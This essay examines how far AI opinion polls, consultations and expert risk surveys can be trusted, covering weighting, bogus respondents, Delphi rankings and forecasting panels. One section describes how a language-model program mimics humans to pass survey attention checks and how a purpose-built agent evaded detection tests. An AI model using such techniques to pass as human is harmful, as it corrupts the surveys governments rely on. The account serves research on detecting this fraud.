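Weighting works well when a sample has too many people of a known type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of adults have a degree, and that 40% of graduates and 60% of everyone else worry about voice-cloning fraud, so 52% of all adults do. If graduates make up 70% of the sample, the raw figure is 46%. Counting each graduate as 0.57 of a person and everyone else as two people brings the figure back to 52%.

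Weighting a poll by age and education works only if the people who answer resemble those of the same age and education who don't, and the pollster can't check this. Suppose half of every age and education group follows AI news closely, and loss of control worries 70% of these followers and 40% of everyone else. Overall, 55% of people are worried. If people who follow the news are twice as likely to answer, the poll shows 60%. Weighting by age and education leaves this at 60%, because the imbalance is the same in every group. There is no official statistic on how many adults follow AI news, so the pollster can't weight by that either. Leaving AI out of the invitation would help, because people couldn't then choose the survey for its subject.

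To compare the effects of recruitment and weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This made the estimate 1 point worse, leaving it 2 points too high. The Facebook survey's estimate was 11 points too high at the time, so most of its error came from who had answered.

The AI poll described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) has a similar problem. Every day since April 2024, an automated system has asked 11 Americans from the opt-in platform Prolific whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, only 412 of its 8,551 respondents, about 5%, were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Average support, on a scale from −3 to +3, fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

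Jones found that support rises slightly with age, so the missing older people don't seem to explain this fairly friendly result. Giving them their proper weight would, if anything, raise the average a little. People who earn money by filling in online forms may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, and weighting by age doesn't correct for that. The decline in support is more trustworthy than the level, because the same platform supplied the answers throughout and the decline fits the worsening mood that Gallup found over the past year.

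Chooi corrected the raw 2024 figures more directly, using the correlation from 2016. This cut the typical error in Trump's share of the vote in each state from 13 points to 5. The method needs a past election with a known result, and surveys about AI have no equivalent.

### Careless and dishonest answers

Weighting also assumes that people's answers are true, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out. On opt-in panels, that is often a bad assumption. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and found that about 4% to 7% of respondents from each opt-in source were bogus. These respondents tended to choose positive answers, like the people who said yes to almost anything in Pew's benchmark test, so their errors don't cancel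 out.

People who say yes to everything distort the results more when the true answer is rare. If 6% of respondents do this and 70% of the others agree with a statement, the poll shows 72%, which hardly matters. If only 2% of the others agree, it shows 8%, four times too many. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to know how many people have suffered a particular harm from AI. If a survey asked whether respondents had lost money to a cloned voice, most of the yes answers could be false, and the government might then give that harm too high a priority.

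False answers are also more common in some groups. In a 2022 experiment by Pew Research Center, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that survey almost certainly wrong. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* reports that very few young people denied the Holocaust when Pew asked its probability panel the question. Surprising findings about young people's views on AI therefore deserve particular suspicion if they come from an opt-in panel.

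Bogus respondents are hard to screen out. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (August 2026) reports a test of three screening methods. Matching respondents to voter records made the estimates less accurate because it removed people whose answers were valid.

### Answers written by AI

Pollsters used to be able to spot bogus respondents by their careless answers. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers carefully. One part reads each page of the survey and enters the answers, with plausible reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other part, an OpenAI language model, composes answers to suit an invented person with a given age, education, income and state, and takes that person's earlier answers into account. The program failed only 10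 of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch people who aren't reading. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led. Lopsided results on AI are much harder to overturn. Politico's September 2026 poll of 2,064 people found a 17-point lead for a pause, which would take about 350 fake answers to erase. A ranking of harms is easier to change because the gaps are often small. If 1,000 people put fraud 3 points ahead of job losses, 30 fake answers would produce a tie.

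Researchers disagree about how often AI chatbots answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by the survey company Prolific, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16%. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that checks devices and past behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Of the five researchers who wrote it, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

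The best evidence so far on AI agents answering online surveys comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to see which tests real humans fail. Five worked well, including one that measures typing rhythm and one that hides instructions in transparent text that software reads and people don't see. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk, and between 9% and 20% on five other online platforms. Some of those who failed online may have been humans who pasted in text or looked things up, and the samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

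Independent experts built six AI agents without knowing the tests, and none of the agents got past them. A seventh, whose designer knew every test, got past the four it tried to evade. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to think few such agents are in use. Their argument is convincing for fraudsters who want the dollar, but much less so for a company or foreign government that wants a particular result, since 52 fake answers at that price would cost about $324. The harder part would be getting enough false accounts onto the panel and having the pollster select them. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so that nobody can prepare for them.

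Respondents who get help from AI are a separate problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, but if many did, some answers to a question such as "what worries you most about AI?" would be chatbot output instead of respondents' own worries. Respondents have less reason to ask for help with multiple-choice questions.

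A government about to commission a poll can guard against AI respondents in a fairly simple but expensive way, by having the organiser choose participants beforehand or interview them face to face. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI is a much greater threat to surveys that anyone can sign up for than to those with preselected participants, and almost no threat to face-to-face interviews. Westwood likewise thinks that samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune.

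### Consultations, where respondents choose themselves

An open consultation has none of these protections, because anyone may reply. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online Delphi study whose first round opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them. The same can happen to a consultation on AI rules worth billions to the companies they affect.

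Even when every response to a consultation is genuine, the mix of respondents is unusual. In 2020 the European Commission consulted on its white paper on AI, which led to the EU's AI Act. It received 1,215 contributions, according to the explanatory memorandum published with the proposed Act in April 2021.

| Respondents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
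| Civil society, including consumer groups and trade unions | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

The 406 citizens who contributed are fewer than one in a million of the EU's roughly 450 million people. A business association can represent thousands of firms, and a trade union millions of workers, but each counts as one contribution. A percentage of the 1,215 contributions is therefore not a share of the citizens, firms or workers a government needs to consider, and it can change whenever another organisation decides to contribute.

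In early 2025 the White House held a larger consultation, asking which priority actions its AI Action Plan should contain. It invited comments from private citizens, academics, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments, and received more than 10,000 by the March deadline, including from OpenAI and Anthropic. The worked example above assumed a consultation of this size but understated how unevenly people respond. A company whose business depends on the plan is thousands of times more likely to comment than a person who has never heard of it. If officials had counted how many comments mentioned each action and treated the totals as the public's priorities, they would mostly have measured who knew about the consultation.

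### Finding harms and counting votes

A consultation is much better at discovering problems than at measuring how many people have them. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 knows of a certain practical obstacle, for example that a proposed safety test would require a hospital to hand over patient records. If 10,000 people respond and these people are as likely to write in as anyone else, the chance that at least one response mentions the obstacle is

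1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000

which is over 99.99%. If they are ten times less likely to write in than others, the chance is still 63%. A count would understate the problem tenfold in that case, but an official who reads the responses would probably learn that it exists, and can then check whether it is real. Nobody needs a representative sample for that.

The EU consultation was useful in this way. Most respondents agreed that there were gaps in the law, but several warned the Commission about duplicated or conflicting obligations. Respondents can report only what they know about, however. The 2020 consultation took place before chatbots became popular, and the Commission's proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Legislators added those rules later. Job applicants who are wrongly rejected will also rarely respond if they never learn that AI was to blame. If they are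 a hundred times less likely to respond than others, the chance in the example drops to about 10%. Officials have to look for such people, for instance by auditing hiring systems or asking legal advice centres what they see.

YouGov has used volunteers for the same purpose. In April 2026, an AI interviewer asked 1,184 members of YouGov's US panel what they would like to say to the heads of the biggest AI companies, and YouGov sorted the conversations into 13 themes. It states that the participants aren't nationally representative, because they had opted in to chatting with the interviewer. The list of themes is still useful, and it includes subjects that many polls leave out, such as the effect of AI companions on relationships. YouGov also reports how many people raised each theme, with 20% for long-term existential risk and 12% for the environment. These percentages apply only to people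 who were willing to discuss AI with an AI, though YouGov in places describes them as shares of Americans or of US adults.

People who respond to a consultation may care more than those who don't, and there is some case for a democratic government giving more weight to strong feelings. A flood of angry responses also warns a minister of a fight, as it did in the British consultation on copyright. But the number of responses also depends on who has spare time, who has heard of the consultation, and who has a trade association that supplies a template. A government that wants to know how strongly people feel can ask a probability sample, which also reaches people who would never have written in.

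## How surveys of AI experts are made and how far they can be trusted

Public polls don't measure how large a harm is or how much of it a given policy would remove, so officials ask specialists. Specialists know more than the average voter about what AI systems can do, but the results also depend on which specialists reply and on how the question is asked, which can shift the typical answer by decades.

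### Ranking 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that have asked experts to compare many AI harms on one scale. In this Delphi study, a team based at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts compared 24 risks from an MIT catalogue, including fraud, discrimination, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

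Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team invited specialists from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public sign-up form, and approached others through professional networks. It could count invitations only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants (40% of the total) came through the public form and professional networks, where the response rate is unknown.

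Specialists who think the risks of AI are overblown have little reason to answer long questionnaires about them, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their participants may be more worried than other experts. Drop-out was a smaller problem, since 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds. The panel leaned towards universities, which employed 45% of those who named an employer. Only nine people worked for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and 12 worked for governments.

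Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 50 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In later rounds, the experts could revise their answers after seeing charts of the group's answers, one another's written reasons, and summaries of those reasons, some written by AI.

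The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they were, without new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
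|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to do mass harm, for instance by hacking or designing weapons) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (races that lead developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

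Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five still exceeded 10% and all 24 exceeded 5%.

The order within the top five isn't meaningful, because the severity scores lie within 0.05 of each other and the intervals overlap heavily. The top two entries also cover some of the same risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both, so a ministry that gave each its own budget might pay twice to address the same danger.

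The drop between the two scenarios is more relevant to setting priorities, because it is close to the share of a harm that policy could remove. By the experts' average estimates, mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 58% and from dangerous capabilities by 44%. But nobody can estimate the cost of "pragmatic mitigations". The team kept the description short to avoid anchoring people on an arbitrary budget, so one expert may have pictured mandatory testing and another a voluntary code. The team also didn't ask which measures would work. Some of the larger drops may reflect higher starting points, since a risk rated at 21% has more room to fall than one rated at 11%.

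### What counts as a catastrophe

The "21.5% chance of catastrophe" covers financial loss, surveillance, the collapse of democracy and six other kinds of harm as well as mass death, which is probably what readers will picture. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the team raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts showed that some losses already exceed $10 billion every year. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equivalent values a death at $100,000, while US regulators usually use a value in the millions.

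Ordinary crime might come close to the financial threshold for "catastrophic". Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert in the institute's survey expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. Five years of losses at that level would total well over $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of that, but an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could assign many points to "catastrophic" without expecting anyone to die.

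Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, and at least one of these tournaments required about 800 million deaths. The highest of these estimates is about 60 times smaller than 21.5%. The estimates are compatible because far more events can cost $100 billion than can kill a tenth of humanity.

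The institute's own survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, used both a low and a high bar in May and June 2026.

| Survey | What counted | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
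| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Earlier tournaments | Much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

Definitions don't explain everything, though. The institute's experts put the chance of the smaller event happening by 2031, if it happened at all, at one in four. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for just one of its 24 risks by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Multiplying two medians is crude, and the Delphi scale included harms that the institute's question left out, such as a total surveillance state. Even so, the Delphi panel seems to have been more worried.

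Part of the gap may come from averaging. The Delphi figures are means, which a minority with very high estimates can pull up. If eight experts in ten say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which is where this effect matters. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

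MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the Delphi study, states that most established frameworks for risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper supports this with the guidelines of two US agencies that manage dams. Engineers can compare their estimates with past dam failures, but nobody can do that for power centralisation. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues more cautiously call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. They also warn against concluding from 18 risks above 10% that at least one catastrophe is very likely, since the risks are probably correlated.

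### Specialists rating their own subjects

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. This kept a specialist in discrimination from guessing about bioweapons, but it meant that different people rated different risks. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the lack of transparency of AI systems. People often choose a subject because it worries them. If biosecurity specialists overrate their subject more than fraud specialists overrate theirs, the ranking will favour biosecurity, and extra rounds will not correct that.

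One question put all 24 risks to every participant, who picked up to three that concerned them most. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

Experts' concern can therefore differ from their risk estimates, much as it does among the public. Saeri and colleagues suggest that respondents may have picked risks outside their field because these were prominent, or that they cared about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, which could mildly affect hundreds of millions of people without causing anywhere near a million deaths. A government that used only the severity ranking would put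 overreliance close to the bottom.

### Asking machine-learning researchers for dates

The longest-running expert surveys on AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For its first, in 2016, it wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Its autumn 2023 survey covered six publication venues and was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analysed its 2,778 replies, which came from only roughly 15% of the researchers invited.

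Grace and colleagues tested how their own wording affected the answers by asking in two ways when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents received fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, and gave the probability that it would happen within each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named the year by which they thought each would be reached. Both formats should logically produce points on the same curve, but the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

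Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally and got a date of 2047 for all *tasks*. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Respondents asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable gave a combined date of 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, although an occupation consists largely of tasks. Some may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or imagined employers adopting the machines, which they were told to ignore.

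The format doesn't always affect the answers. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have experiences such as pleasure or pain, and found no significant difference between the formats. A survey organiser therefore can't correct for the effect in advance, but can easily measure it by giving each format to a random half of the sample.

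Forecast dates also depend on which experts are surveyed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, in which the conference someone attended significantly affected every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress and were more certain of it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 11 years earlier than the rest.

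Asking the same experts again doesn't produce stable dates either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people from the 2016 survey. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060. Experts have reason to update their forecasts as evidence comes in, so this isn't strictly unreliability. But a 14-year move within three years, in the opposite direction to the 13-year move between 2022 and 2023, suggests that a single survey's date needs a very wide margin.

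Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents rated each scenario separately, as the public does in polls that ask about one harm at a time, so they could express high concern about all of them.

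These figures are now out of date. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. Language models largely drafted the review under the researchers' direction. The survey had appeared in a journal only in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. A regulator who cites it today is citing researchers who had not yet seen AI agents work for hours on their own.

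### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its panel in June 2025 to avoid this kind of ageing. It surveys more than 300 experts each month, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, and plans to continue until 2028. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on any subject, and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their answers in writing, and most questions concern things that can be checked later.

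Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the first three rounds and split the variation in experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variation = average uncertainty within each expert + disagreement between experts

Roughly half of the variation came from differences between the experts' best guesses, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So about half would remain even if all the experts came to share the same best guess. A published median does not show either source of variation.

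Because the Forecasting Research Institute keeps the same people on its panel, it can also check whether their answers change. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which the printing press scores higher than the credit card. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. The experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. This is some evidence that the answers are stable, but with averages around 8, one point either way covers much of the range that anyone would seriously consider.

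Precise questions can exclude relevant events. In the round on major risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The round closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Strict criteria prevent arguments about who was right, but a minister who wants to know whether governments will intervene would surely have counted the order.

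### A forecast of votes that became a probability

In its first round, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of that scenario.

The experts hadn't been asked for a chance. The question was what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Critics on an online forum pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, she expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects a share b to choose it anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is then

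expected vote for "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 80% and b is 15%, an answer of 23% means that p is about 12%. If a is 60% and b is 5%, the same answer means that p is about 33%. Only an expert who trusts the panel to vote unanimously and correctly would give the same number for both questions. At least one panel member later said that he had answered the simpler question instead, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions, and no calculation can now separate them.

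The critics also objected that the scenarios had no option for respondents who expected less than "slow" progress. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some panel members had complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. The critics' objection is weaker now for software, because AI agents often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

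It was sensible for the institute to ask about votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was "rapid" but nobody can dispute how the panel voted. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Its researchers added that this was one of 18 questions and that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. But they accepted the correction, and the revised report says the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". A better design would have asked for the plain probability as well as the expected vote.

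The institute's experts later estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from AI separately for slow and rapid progress. For 2100, the median was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If everything short of rapid progress counts as slow, the overall risk is about 3% with a 12% chance of rapid progress and about 4.6% with a 33% chance, so the misreported question changes the result by a factor of about one and a half. The scenario matters more for 2030, when the estimate is about twelve times higher with rapid progress (1%) than with slow progress (0.08%), so a panel that misjudges the speed of AI progress will also misjudge the near-term danger.

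### How well experts have forecast

The best evidence on experts' accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other relevant fields. They forecast individually and in groups, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 9% and 1%.

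By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is a good reason to ask a panel instead of one adviser.

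On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

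On each question, the specialists were less wrong than the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those factors would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so the evidence is probably closer to a single result of three to one. The specialists also expected more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and on those questions the superforecasters were more accurate. The specialists may have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general.

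Experts in more recent surveys expect AI to advance sooner. Respondents to the 2023 survey of machine-learning authors expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040, though helping is an easier test than solving. Even the newer forecasts may be too cautious, judging by the panel's forecasts for software. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before that survey round had closed.

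None of this shows whether experts overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe. If they underestimate how fast AI will improve, their risk estimates may be too low, since they consider catastrophe more likely if progress is faster. But Saeri and colleagues point to research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, and because such outcomes are rare, the specialists' estimates may be too high. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The next large group of questions won't be resolved until 2030, so a government that has to choose between 6% and 1% before then can't use track records to decide.

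### Why experts disagree

The gap between specialists and superforecasters is much smaller than the gaps between individuals. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so an average of the two figures would not represent either group's view.

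Some of the disagreement among experts is linked to how familiar they are with AI safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, about 10% of the 1,090 he invited. He asked how well they knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Some 63% had at most heard of the term. Only 15% of those who knew a related term, "scalable oversight", agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

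Field's data are too weak to support his suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field randomly assigned participants to read short passages, three of them warnings about technology, their views barely changed. This result doesn't support his explanation either, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study would do.

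His survey also shows how easily a headline could exaggerate agreement. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than people claim can consistently hold both views, so the 77% is weak evidence of how much priority these experts would give these risks.

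Answers differed most between occupations. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most had taken part in the fellowship that funded Field's study. But the differences are in the direction we would expect if interests affected judgement, since safety researchers' grants depend on others taking the danger seriously and industry salaries depend on selling AI. We would also expect them if people chose jobs that fit their existing beliefs, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

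Occupation made less difference in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute compared its groups of experts in pairs on questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. People in the AI industry, about a quarter of whom worked for five leading companies, made much the same forecasts as economists and policy researchers. Commercial interest therefore doesn't seem to distort panel members' forecasts of progress much, though the comparisons didn't cover judgements about which harms deserve attention or who should pay to prevent them.

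Experts' interests are more likely to affect judgements about who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. The Delphi panel assigned most of this responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data can't resolve. The panel included many academics but only nine employees of leading AI companies, and a different mix of participants might have assigned responsibility differently. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the many co-authors work there. The team reports that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, and the results show no sign of any.

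Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is good advice, because a company's leaders can raise money by promising fast progress. But forecasts from people with a financial stake can still be right. The leaders of AI companies predicted much faster progress than the median expert on the institute's panel, and where AI forecasts have since been tested, most of the surprises have been in the direction of faster progress.

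## Where the public and experts disagree about AI risks, and why

Polls and expert surveys usually ask different questions, which may explain gaps between their results. A few surveys have asked the public and specialists the same questions, but their results seem to conflict. Americans are much more pessimistic than AI experts about AI in general, yet they consider one specific kind of AI disaster far less likely than experts do.

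### Pew's comparison

The largest comparison is a Pew report by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had published or presented at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade shows and meetings on ethics and government.

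About 12% of the 8,377 people on Pew's list completed the survey. After the first invitations drew few replies, Pew rewrote them to stress the topic and added a $25 gift card. Of those who answered, 74% were men, 40% were students, 66% worked at a university and 21% worked for a private company. So "AI expert" in this survey mostly means an academic, often early in their career, and seldom someone who builds the leading commercial systems.

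| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive over 20 years | 17% | 74% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States overall | 17% | 56% |
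| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |

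The two groups also agreed about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little than too much. Most experts would not resist new rules, though a regulator who saw only the top half of the table might expect them to.

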